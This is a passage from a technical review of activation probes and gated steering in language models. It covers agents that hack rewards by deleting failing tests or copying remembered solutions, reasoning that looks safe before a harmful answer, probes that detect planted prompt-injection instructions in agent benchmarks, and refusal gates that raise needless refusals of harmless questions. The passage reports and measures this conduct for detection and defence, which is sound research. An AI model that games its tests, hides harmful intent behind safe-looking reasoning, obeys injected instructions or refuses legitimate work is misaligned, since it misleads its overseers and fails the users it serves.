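The linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87 at detecting invented items in long factual answers. Three measures of the model's uncertainty scored about 0.71, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the probe caught 65 per cent of invented items and semantic entropy caught 39 per cent. The probe did equally well on a kind of medical question absent from its training, and reached 0.86 at detecting wrong answers to maths problems,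 where the best uncertainty measure reached 0.79. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token-level uncertainty beat the linear probe on short trivia questions.

Fine-tuning small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the AUROC on long answers to 0.90, but also changed the model that writes the answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, an unconstrained version won only 36 per cent of comparisons with the original model. When Obeso and colleagues penalised departures from the original's output probabilities, the win rate rose to about half and the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

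The labels are the weak point of these tests. When the researchers planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged items. If a fifth of the items in real answers were invented and the error rates were the same, about 44 per cent of the "invented" labels would be wrong. Random labelling errors would make a probe look worse than it is, but systematic ones could make it look better, for example if the labeller tends to mark obscure facts as invented and the probe learns to detect obscurity.

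A probe on one model usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal AUROC on text written by another model. The length of the answers in the training data mattered more than which model wrote the text. Probes trained only on short answers, which are much cheaper to label, scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many short examples they had. On short answers, probes trained on long ones scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

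### Agents that cheat on their tasks

An agent hacks its reward when it satisfies the test of success without doing the task, for example by deleting a unit test that its code fails. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, measured how often this happened in Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models. On three common agent benchmarks, between 50 and 96 per cent of runs contained hacking. These rates are high partly because hacking here includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions. At a base rate of 50 per cent, false alarms are much less of a problem than in the earlier examples. A probe that caught 60 per cent of hacks and flagged 10 per cent of honest runs would have a precision of 86 per cent.

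The probes use a difference-of-means direction computed from simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. The direction therefore isn't specific to code. But if descriptions of cheating activate it, an agent that only reads about cheating could set off a false alarm.

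Goodfire also reports that the probes caught hacks that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed. These cases are a good reason to run both detectors, but they don't show which is better overall. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the written reasoning leaves out. Across seven reasoning models, 3 to 12 per cent of samples, depending on the model and dataset, had reasoning that looked safe but a final answer that was harmful.

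Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on activations from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the answer would be harmful. Taking the maximum over tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.72 for the last token alone. Language models judging the written reasoning scored between 0.66 and 0.88, though the probes may have done better partly because they were trained on labelled examples of harm. The cases that matter most here are those where the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, and the probes detected only about 40 per cent of them at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. A probe trained on one safety dataset could also fail badly on another, with AUROCs from 0.31 to 0.88 across the seven models.

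The definition of a hack also affects the result. If an agent deletes a failing test but a second test still fails, a label based on successful cheating would treat the run as honest. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled attempts and successes separately in 173,561 programming runs by Qwen3-8B, and found that training on attempts substantially improved detection. Prompts that allowed or encouraged shortcuts elicited most of the hacking. When the prompt was neutral and the agent couldn't edit the tests, only 0.9 per cent of 4,000 runs contained any hacking, so Goodfire's rates don't carry over to every model and task.

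Jiang and colleagues' best monitor had an AUROC of 0.997 on problems absent from training, averaged over comparisons between honest and cheating runs on the same problem. Comparing runs within each problem prevents the monitor from scoring well by recognising which problems invite cheating. The monitor combines activation scores with 22 features of the finished files, so the figure doesn't measure the probe alone. The GPT-5.4 judge that labelled the runs also saw an analysis of how the test files had changed. Where the tests were editable, 98.2 per cent of cheating runs changed them, so comparing the files before and after would catch nearly every case, though it would also flag honest edits. The activations are more useful before the files are finished, when there is still time to stop the agent. For this purpose, the researchers built a version that averages the eight highest token scores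 so far.

### Planted instructions and shortcuts in the test data

Dong and colleagues report some of the strongest detection results in this literature. They ran agents in AgentDojo under 92 combinations of task type, attack and agent instruction, trained probes on eight of them, and tested the probes on sixteen others in which all three elements were new. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. Even a probe trained on a single combination reached 0.944 on GLM-5.2. Either the models have a very general internal signal of planted instructions, or all the combinations share some simpler cue.

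To look for such a cue, Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a classifier on seven numbers that don't come from the model's activations. Four give the position in the conversation, and three measure the length of the prompt and the tool outputs. On the usual test, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. AgentDojo inserts its instructions at predictable points, which usually makes the tool output longer. Comparing a probe with a random direction doesn't control for this, because a random direction isn't trained to detect position or length.

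Kale and Vishwanath then built harder comparisons for six open models. They matched each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task with no planted instruction. They also replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same formatting, or with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table gives the median share of each type of example that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The standard probe follows Dong and colleagues' method, and the retrained probe was also trained on clean runs, harmless notices and attacks without special formatting.

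| Test case | Should the probe flag it? | Standard, familiar applications | Retrained, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Retrained, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without the formatting | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

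The standard probe had learned something about the attacks themselves, since it ranked an attack above its clean twin with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. Retraining raised this to 0.98. Both probes scored nearly perfectly on the usual test, so it could not distinguish them. Each kind of added example mainly reduced false alarms on that same kind. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on clean twins from 57 to 22 per cent but left the rate on harmless notices at 89 per cent. Adding only harmless notices cut the rate on notices to 12 per cent.

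With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the retrained probe caught a median of 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications it caught 82 per cent, about the same as the standard probe's 80 per cent. Some of the success in the training applications may come from memorising the attacker's account, because AgentDojo reuses one account per application.

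False-alarm rates of 70 or 80 per cent on clean twins may overstate how often a gate would raise false alarms across all turns, because the twins come from the moments at which an attack would have arrived. On all six models in Dong and colleagues' live test, the gate preserved more success on clean tasks than constant intervention did. That would be unlikely if it had fired at nearly every turn. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through screenshots and text, had earlier used a similar comparison at matching steps, but with only 80 runs, 20 of them for testing. Anyone reporting a new probe for planted instructions should include such a comparison, because the ordinary AUROC is now hard to interpret without one.

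### How many labels a probe needs

Many public safety datasets have a related flaw, in that the words alone give the label away. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six larger datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. For instance, a request about printing passable twenty-pound notes is paired with one about printing passable stage money. They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels, and measured the error, defined as 1 − AUROC. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, the results fit

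floor = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × K / (K + D√N),

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels and K is 3,400. The floor is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.86 with 10,000, and the ceiling is 0.90. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach about 0.81 with 1,000 labels. The fit is approximate, with a typical deviation of 0.03 and a largest one of 0.115, and the constants differ between tasks, model families and probe designs.

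These figures are for a probe that reads every layer and every token. A simple last-token probe gets close to its best performance with fewer labels, but the larger probe does better when labels are plentiful. The 256 examples that gave an AUROC of 0.909 on planted instructions seem to have been enough because the test was easy. With either design, a subtler problem will probably need thousands.

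One alternative is to use single neurons as detectors, which requires no labelled examples. A neuron in a feed-forward network computes one number from the incoming activation and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose each neuron from the passages that activated it most, automated descriptions of it, and a readout of what it contributes to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

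The usual objection to reading single neurons is that one neuron often fires on several unrelated subjects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) partly answers this with the finding that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adds the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Because the neuron adds the same name in both cases, its output is easy to interpret, but a security monitor built on it would also flag discussions of the Gospel. Neurons are probably most useful as a stopgap when a new problem appears and nobody has labelled any examples yet. Even then, the operator needs ordinary traffic to set a threshold.

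### From a score to an abstention

These recordings show that a model's activations contain a good deal of information about stakes, invented facts, cheating and planted instructions, and that probes can read it with little compute. They can't show that intervening helps, because the model wrote the text after each alarm without any intervention. Abstaining is the easiest action to evaluate, since it replaces the answer with "I don't know" regardless of what the model would have written.

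Obeso and colleagues tested the probe on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Software checked the probe's score at each token and stopped the answer if any score passed a threshold. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 per cent of the questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Lowering the threshold reduced the number of attempts and raised the share that were correct. Abstaining at random would have left that share unchanged on average, so the probe was stopping wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

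To be worthwhile, the gate must also do better than abstaining from every question. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model that is wrong more than 70 per cent of the time would do better to abstain from every question than to answer them all. Obeso and colleagues found that meaningfully reducing invented facts meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for real use. A warning or a web search might have preserved some of those answers, but finding out would require running the model again with the intervention in place.

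## Experiments in which a probe triggers refusal

Researchers can make a language model refuse more often by adding a refusal vector to its activations. This vector is usually the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) added such a vector on every input to three small open models, which then refused nearly all of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). But one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered only 4 per cent of the safe questions in XSTest, down from 92 per cent. These questions look dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process.

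*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several refusal directions. With each, stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, so choosing a different direction doesn't solve the problem.

Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds the refusal vector only when a prompt looks harmful. Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced it in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), and many later methods extend it or use it as a baseline.

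### How CAST works

CAST needs a refusal vector, which is the triggered action, and a condition vector, which does the job of a probe. Lee and colleagues prepared them in four steps:

1. For the refusal vector, they took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests, and attached typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"). This gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over the opening words only.
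2. For the condition vector, they had a language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. Here they averaged the activations over the whole prompt.
3. In each set, they subtracted the overall mean and took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the examples vary most. With contrasting examples, this tends to be the direction that separates the two groups.
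4. They searched for the layer and threshold at which the condition vector best separated harmful from harmless training prompts.

When a prompt arrives, the software compares its activation h with the condition vector c:

similarity = cos(h, proj_c h) = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c. The similarity runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike the score of an ordinary linear probe, does not depend on the length of h. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a function that limits extreme values.) If the similarity is on the harmful side of the threshold θ, the software adds the refusal vector v at strength α:

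h′ = h + α·v

Which side of the threshold counts as harmful varies, so the search in step 4 also chooses the side. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the gate reads layer 7 and fires when the similarity is below 0.048. Thresholds don't carry over between models. Useful values were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

The software makes this comparison once, during prefill. If the gate fires, it adds the refusal vector for every token of the answer.

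### Choosing what to refuse

The same method can target particular subjects. Lee and colleagues rewrote Alpaca prompts to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, and extracted a condition vector for each category. An operator can combine these into rules such as "hate speech or legal opinions", which fires if either similarity passes its own threshold. The two checks can run at different layers.

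Reversing the gate's comparison makes it fire on everything outside a category, so a health assistant could refuse all questions that aren't about health. The reversed gate also worked on subjects absent from training, such as gambling and malware, because it only has to detect what is allowed. It worked less well when the allowed category was legal opinions than when it was hate speech, because legal prompts are closer in meaning to the others.

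Each condition joined by "or" adds its own false alarms. If five conditions each fire on 2 per cent of harmless prompts, together they could fire on as many as 10 per cent. Requiring two conditions at once reduces false alarms but increases misses. *GAVEL* describes a later system that builds its rules from smaller elements, such as making a threat or processing a payment, to improve precision.

### CAST's original results

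Lee and colleagues tested the general harmfulness gate on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, gated | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
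| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

The gate kept most of the extra refusals of harmful prompts, and needless refusals rose by at most 6.6 percentage points. Some of the remaining failures come from the steering rather than the detector, since Danube 3 refused only 77 per cent of harmful prompts even under constant steering.

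For Hermes 2 Pro, gating raised the rate of correct refusals by 64 percentage points and the rate of needless refusals by 1.4 points. If a correct refusal does 20 times as much good as a needless one does harm, gating is better than either never or always intervening when between about 0.1 and 23 per cent of prompts are harmful. If the good and harm are equal, never intervening is better than gating when fewer than about 2 per cent of prompts are harmful.

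These figures probably overstate how well the gate works. The harmless prompts for both training and testing came from Alpaca, and few of them look dangerous. One example in the paper is a request for two countries that use the euro. A gate could do well on this test by recognising the style of an Alpaca prompt. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) had a related problem in *SteeringSafety* when they used a CAST-style gate to reduce bias. Their bias questions resembled the Alpaca prompts used for calibration, and the gate fired too often.

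### Measuring needless refusal

A test of a refusal gate should measure how often the model complies with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how good its other answers are. Sheng and colleagues' rerun of CAST shows why the last measure matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST raised the average success rate against jailbreaks from 48 to 81 per cent and only slightly lowered the share of XSTest questions answered, from 92.4 to 90.0 per cent. But accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell from 45 and 81 per cent to zero. The same happened on the other two models. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the gate misclassifying maths problems as malicious prompts.

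This failure isn't inherent to CAST. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tuned CAST themselves on four models, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by between 0.07 and 3.4 points. But they found that CAST could make a model refuse harmless prompts. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that it had answered and had another model write variations of them. Some variations kept the harmful aim, while others were harmless prompts with the same structure or the same alarming words. Llama-3.1-8B refused 2.9 per cent of the harmless variations without steering, 29.2 per cent with CAST and 52.2 per cent with constant steering. CAST lowered this model's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, so a general exam can miss needless refusals.

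The harmless variations are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would get far fewer refusals. The variations are useful for comparing gates, but an operator needs real traffic to estimate the refusal rate in a service.

Results also depend on how researchers identify refusals. Canesse and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that agreed with human annotators on 92.6 per cent of 202 responses but missed 11 of the 78 refusals the annotators found, so it slightly undercounts both kinds of refusal. Searching for typical refusal phrases is less reliable, because strong steering can make a model's output incoherent. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that phrase searches then count garbled refusals as compliance, which makes attacks look more successful and needless refusals look rarer.

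Later work has changed most parts of CAST. Luo, Wei and Zhao, in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, read the output of the feed-forward networks instead of the residual stream, which they argue mixes too much information together. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) replaces the on/off gate with a soft one. AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a learned matrix instead of using an explicit threshold. The resulting vector is close to zero for harmless training prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. In Sheng and colleagues' own tests, AlphaSteer resisted at least 92 per cent of jailbreaks on average with little loss elsewhere. In Canesse and colleagues' tests, it usually refused fewer harmless variations than CAST, but it lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points.

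### SafeSwitch

*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeSwitch, a system designed to avoid intervening when the model would refuse a harmful request anyway. It uses two small neural networks as probes, one to estimate the probability that the request is harmful and the other to estimate the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies the two probabilities and intervenes if the result is above 0.5. For example, if a request is 90 per cent likely to be harmful but the model is only 30 per cent likely to answer it, the result is 0.27 and SafeSwitch doesn't intervene.

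The first probe reads only the prompt. The second runs after the model has generated three tokens, because the start of an answer often indicates whether the model is complying. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combined probes reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and true-positive rate) of over 90 per cent. A single probe trained to predict harmful answers directly scored at least 4 points lower when both approaches read only the prompt.

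The triggered action also differs from CAST's. Han and colleagues used refusals written by GPT-4 to train an addition to the model's final matrix, which turns activations into token probabilities. When the gate fires, the software switches on this "refusal head". The resulting refusals include explanations more often than the model's own. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share that gave reasons and suggestions rose from 33 to 70 per cent, which should make needless refusals somewhat less annoying.

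Han and colleagues compared the gate with the unmodified model, a refusal head that was always on, and a prompt telling the model to be safe. The table gives the results for two of their four models. Needless refusals are refusals of harmless prompts chosen because a model might mistake them for harmful ones. The last column is the share of answers to ordinary requests that a judge preferred to a reference answer.

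| Model and method | Harmful requests answered | Needless refusals | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 58.1% | 26.5% | 32.6% |
| Refusal head always on | 2.3% | 63.5% | 17.2% |
| Safety prompt | 49.4% | 36.5% | 29.9% |
| SafeSwitch | 6.6% | 37.5% | 30.6% |
| Ministral-8B, unmodified | 80.9% | 21.0% | 37.7% |
| Refusal head always on | 0.8% | 98.0% | 3.6% |
| Safety prompt | 12.4% | 89.0% | 13.0% |
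| SafeSwitch | 7.6% | 44.5% | 32.2% |

SafeSwitch is better than leaving the refusal head on. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caused about as many needless refusals as the safety prompt but prevented far more harmful answers. Needless refusals still rose by 9 to 23.5 points across the four models. Among other false alarms, the probes flagged factual questions about historical events and questions about violent games and films. They also missed harmful requests hidden among harmless ones.

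Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on data from the same two benchmarks they used to measure safety, SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM. When they trained it on TrustLLM alone, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29.6 per cent of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, the benchmark in the table, instead of 6.6 per cent. That is still half the unmodified model's rate. This experiment varied the refusal head's training data, so it tests how well the refusal head generalises and provides little evidence about the probes.

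### Blocking an agent's actions

For an agent, the equivalent of a refusal is to block a tool call. *AASE* (2026), a preprint from Google, presents several probes, including one for this purpose called Agent Action Gating. It checks the model's activations for signs that the agent has read an injected instruction. On 262 prompts from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the probe detected every attack on all seven models tested, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 1.00.

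A detection rate of 100 per cent is easy to reach with a low enough threshold, so it means little without the false-positive rate. If the detection rate and the AUROC come from the same data, the AUROC gives a lower limit on the false-positive rate. The AUROC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, so an AUROC of 0.88 leaves an area of 0.12 above the curve. All of that area lies at thresholds too strict to catch every attack, so a threshold that catches them all must have a false-positive rate of at least 12 per cent. If errors were independent, an agent making ten harmless tool calls would have at least a 72 per cent chance of one or more being blocked. The problem could be much smaller on the models with AUROCs near 1.

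AASE's baseline is Llama Guard 3, a separate text classifier. The activation probes had a true-positive rate of 88 per cent, against 50 per cent for Llama Guard, and took 19 to 92 milliseconds, depending on the model, against Llama Guard's 306. A probe is expected to be faster, but the difference in detection is harder to interpret, because AASE's threshold is adjustable and a fair comparison would hold the false-positive rate equal. Detection may also be worse on unfamiliar attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts on 18 datasets and found that standard cross-validation gave AUROCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than tests on datasets left out of training.

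### Whether gating removes the trade-off

Gating removes the trade-off between safety and needless refusal only if the probe separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. Otherwise, the operator still faces it when setting the threshold. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tested this on two models and found that lower thresholds caught most of the harmful prompts but had poor precision. A threshold can also be too strict. In tests on toxic text, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* found that CAST's gate often didn't fire, which left the model's abilities intact but limited the reduction in toxicity.

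Comparing the real gate with a random one helps to show how much of the trade-off remains. The random gate would apply the always-on intervention to a random share of prompts, with the share set so that it prevented as many harmful answers as the real gate. The table shows how much each gate raises needless refusals, in percentage points. The random gate's figures are calculated from the published results and assume that the gated and always-on versions steer equally strongly.

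| Gate and harmless prompts | Model | Rise with gate | Rise with random gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, everyday requests | Hermes 2 Pro | 1.4 | 74 |
| CAST, everyday requests | Zephyr | 6.6 | 78 |
| CAST, variations of harmful prompts | Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 22 |
| CAST, variations of harmful prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | 16.2 | 24 |
| CAST, variations of harmful prompts | Gemma-3-4B | 22.0 | 41 |
| CAST, variations of harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 43 |
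| SafeSwitch, prompts that look harmful | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 26 |
| SafeSwitch, prompts that look harmful | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 | 34 |
| SafeSwitch, prompts that look harmful | Yi-1.5-9B | 20.0 | 40 |
| SafeSwitch, prompts that look harmful | Ministral-8B | 23.5 | 70 |

On everyday requests, the gate nearly removes the trade-off. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it still beats random intervention every time, but it causes between a third and two-thirds as many extra refusals. The remaining extra refusals mainly affect people whose legitimate questions sound dangerous, such as security researchers and novelists.

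*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* compares steering with a fixed refusal message, both triggered by the same detector, and finds little difference in needless refusals. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the unmodified model refused 32.5 per cent. The detector wrongly flagged 21 per cent of the set, and refusals rose to 46.3 per cent with steering and 47.5 per cent with the fixed message, at the same rate of successful attacks. Steering produced a refusal on 94 per cent of the false alarms, so an operator who only wants refusals might as well use the simpler fixed message. On XSTest, the detector flagged almost nothing, and both methods stayed at the unmodified model's refusal rate of 2 per cent.

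## Experiments in which a probe switches steering on or sets its strength

A fixed message can replace a steered refusal, but it can't make a continuation less toxic or an answer more accurate. Steering aims to do this by adding a vector to the model's activations at every token:

h ← h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of steering, and α sets its strength. Usually, v is the mean activation on examples of wanted behaviour minus the mean on examples of unwanted behaviour. An intermediate α works best. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on two sets of reasoning questions rose as steering became stronger, then fell at the highest strength.

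The side effects of constant steering are easiest to see on text unrelated to the target. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* includes a demonstration that steers a model away from bananas, which stand in for toxic content. Given the prompt "Once upon a time", the constantly steered model wrote about creating an instance of a class in a computer program.

Constant steering can also sharply lower exam scores. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested a related method, which fixes one internal feature linked to refusal at a high value. Applying it to every prompt cut accuracy on MMLU from 68.8 to 36.0 per cent and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 82.5 to 35.6 per cent. Applying it only to prompts classified as unsafe left these scores at 66.2 and 84.7 per cent. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts still rose from 58 to 86 per cent, compared with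 96 per cent under constant steering.

### Scaling the steering by a probe's score

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) attaches a probe to each steered layer and mixes the original activation with the steered one according to the probe's score g(h):

h ← (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·(h + αv) = h + α·g(h)·v

A token with a score of 0.9 gets nine-tenths of the full change, and a token with a score of 0.05 gets a twentieth.

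The probes are trained on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. The individual tokens have no labels, so each probe trains on the average activation of each sentence and then scores single tokens when the model is running. With so few examples and thousands of coordinates, a probe could separate the two groups by chance, so the researchers reduce the activations to five principal components before training. When the model is running, each probe reads activations that have already been steered at earlier layers. If that steering has worked, the score falls and later layers are steered less.

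In the main test, three models continued prompts written to elicit toxic text, and a classifier scored the results. The researchers measured side effects with MMLU and with perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. Perplexity rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the words that come next in the text. The table shows the lowest toxicity, in per cent, that each method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5 per cent or lowering MMLU by more than 3 per cent.

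| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Constant steering, difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same steering, scaled by DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

The gate lowers toxicity here because it lets the operator steer harder without losing more of the model's other abilities. DSAS also lowered toxicity on all three models when the researchers combined it with two other steering methods. Constant steering is a good control in this experiment because a probe that scored every token 0.5 would amount to constant steering at half strength, and the researchers tried a range of constant strengths. The improvement must therefore come from varying the steering strength from token to token.

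CAST remains competitive on the largest model. It beat four of the five DSAS variants there and left MMLU unchanged.

Neither measure of side effects covers the steered text. A gate that doesn't turn steering on for Wikipedia text or exam questions will do well on both, even if the answers it does steer are garbled, and a toxicity classifier may well rate garbled text as non-toxic. Garbled output seems to be a real risk. In the banana demonstration, the model with difference-of-means steering and DSAS continued a prompt about a monkey's breakfast with a nearly meaningless passage about numbered files. The other two steering methods did better with DSAS and produced text about cheese and about apples.

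### Choosing which coordinates to change

Even when a gate fires correctly, the steering vector changes thousands of coordinates, and many of them carry no information about the problem. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a filter that decides separately for each coordinate and each token:

h ← h + α·g(h)·(m ⊙ v)

Each entry of the mask m is 0 or 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The gate g can come from CAST or DSAS. A coordinate has to pass two checks before the software changes it:

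- The first check happens once, in advance. It measures how well the coordinate alone separates toxic examples from harmless ones, and keeps the coordinate only if its AUROC is much further from 0.5 than chance would explain. With 700 examples of each kind, that means below about 0.39 or above 0.61.
- The second check happens at every token. The researchers fit a bell curve to the coordinate's values in each group, and the software changes the coordinate only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve.

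If a coordinate averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, the software changes it only when its value is above 1. This cut-off assumes that toxic and harmless text are equally common. If only 1 per cent of text were toxic and there were no other gate, the same calculation would give a cut-off of about 3.3. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest adjusting for the base rate but leave testing this to future work.

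Without steering, 6.52 per cent of Gemma-3-4B's continuations were toxic. DSAS reduced this to 3.52 per cent, and DSAS and GAPS together reduced it to 0.48 per cent. The model's average probability for the correct MMLU answer fell from 0.586 to 0.573 with DSAS and 0.569 with both. On Qwen-3-1.7B, toxicity fell from 6.42 per cent to 4.06 per cent with DSAS and 2.32 per cent with DSAS and GAPS together.

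A second task was to stop the models from mentioning subjects such as football or clouds. On Gemma, CAST reduced mentions to 65 per cent of their usual rate, and adding GAPS reduced them to 49 per cent. On Qwen, adding GAPS made less difference, lowering the figure from 67 to 61 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the check at every token. Used alone, it beat the advance check in seven of eight comparisons, so whether a coordinate currently shows the problem seems to matter more than whether it ever does.

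The DSAS and GAPS comparisons both choose each method's steering strength using the same scores they report, which probably makes every method look better than it would be in a deployed service. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for steering, instead fixes the strength beforehand using separate data.

### Calculating the strength from the probe

DSAS and GAPS still leave the maximum strength α to trial and error. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, calculate the strength for each input from a linear probe that predicts the model's error. Their method is called Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA). For a linear probe, the smallest change that brings the sum w·h + b down to a chosen limit t is

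h ← h − ((w·h + b − t) / ‖w‖²)·w, if w·h + b > t

If the sum is below the limit, the activation doesn't change. Suppose w has length 1 and the limit is 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5. An activation with a sum of 2.2 then moves 2.2 units against the probe's direction, and one with a sum of 0.3 moves 0.3 units.

MERA uses labelled data to calibrate when to steer. If no setting gives a confident improvement, it does not steer. The "abstention" in its name refers to this decision, and the model still answers the question. This safeguard is useful because steering often doesn't work. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that many models showed no improvement from the steering methods it tested, and some got worse. However, the safeguard depends on the calibration data, so a service whose users ask questions unlike those in the data would need to calibrate again.

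*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) says that MERA is notably more accurate than several other steering methods, but that it is designed mainly for tasks with labelled answers and does not directly address open-ended writing. The toxicity results in the DSAS paper are consistent with this limitation. MERA reached 13.2, 4.6 and 15.3 per cent on the three models, about the same as constant steering.

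### Testing the model's response first

The gate of Yu and colleagues, which makes a small trial edit before the full one, doesn't rely on recognising the problem at all. The software runs the prompt with and without the trial edit and compares the activations at each later layer m:

E = median over m of ‖h′(m) − h(m)‖

If E is above a threshold, the software applies the full edit; otherwise it leaves the model unedited. The full edit comes from one of several small trained modules. The software tries them all and keeps the one that makes the model's prediction least uncertain.

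Yu and colleagues also ran the system without the gate, which shows what the gate contributes. The table gives percentage accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and on MMLU.

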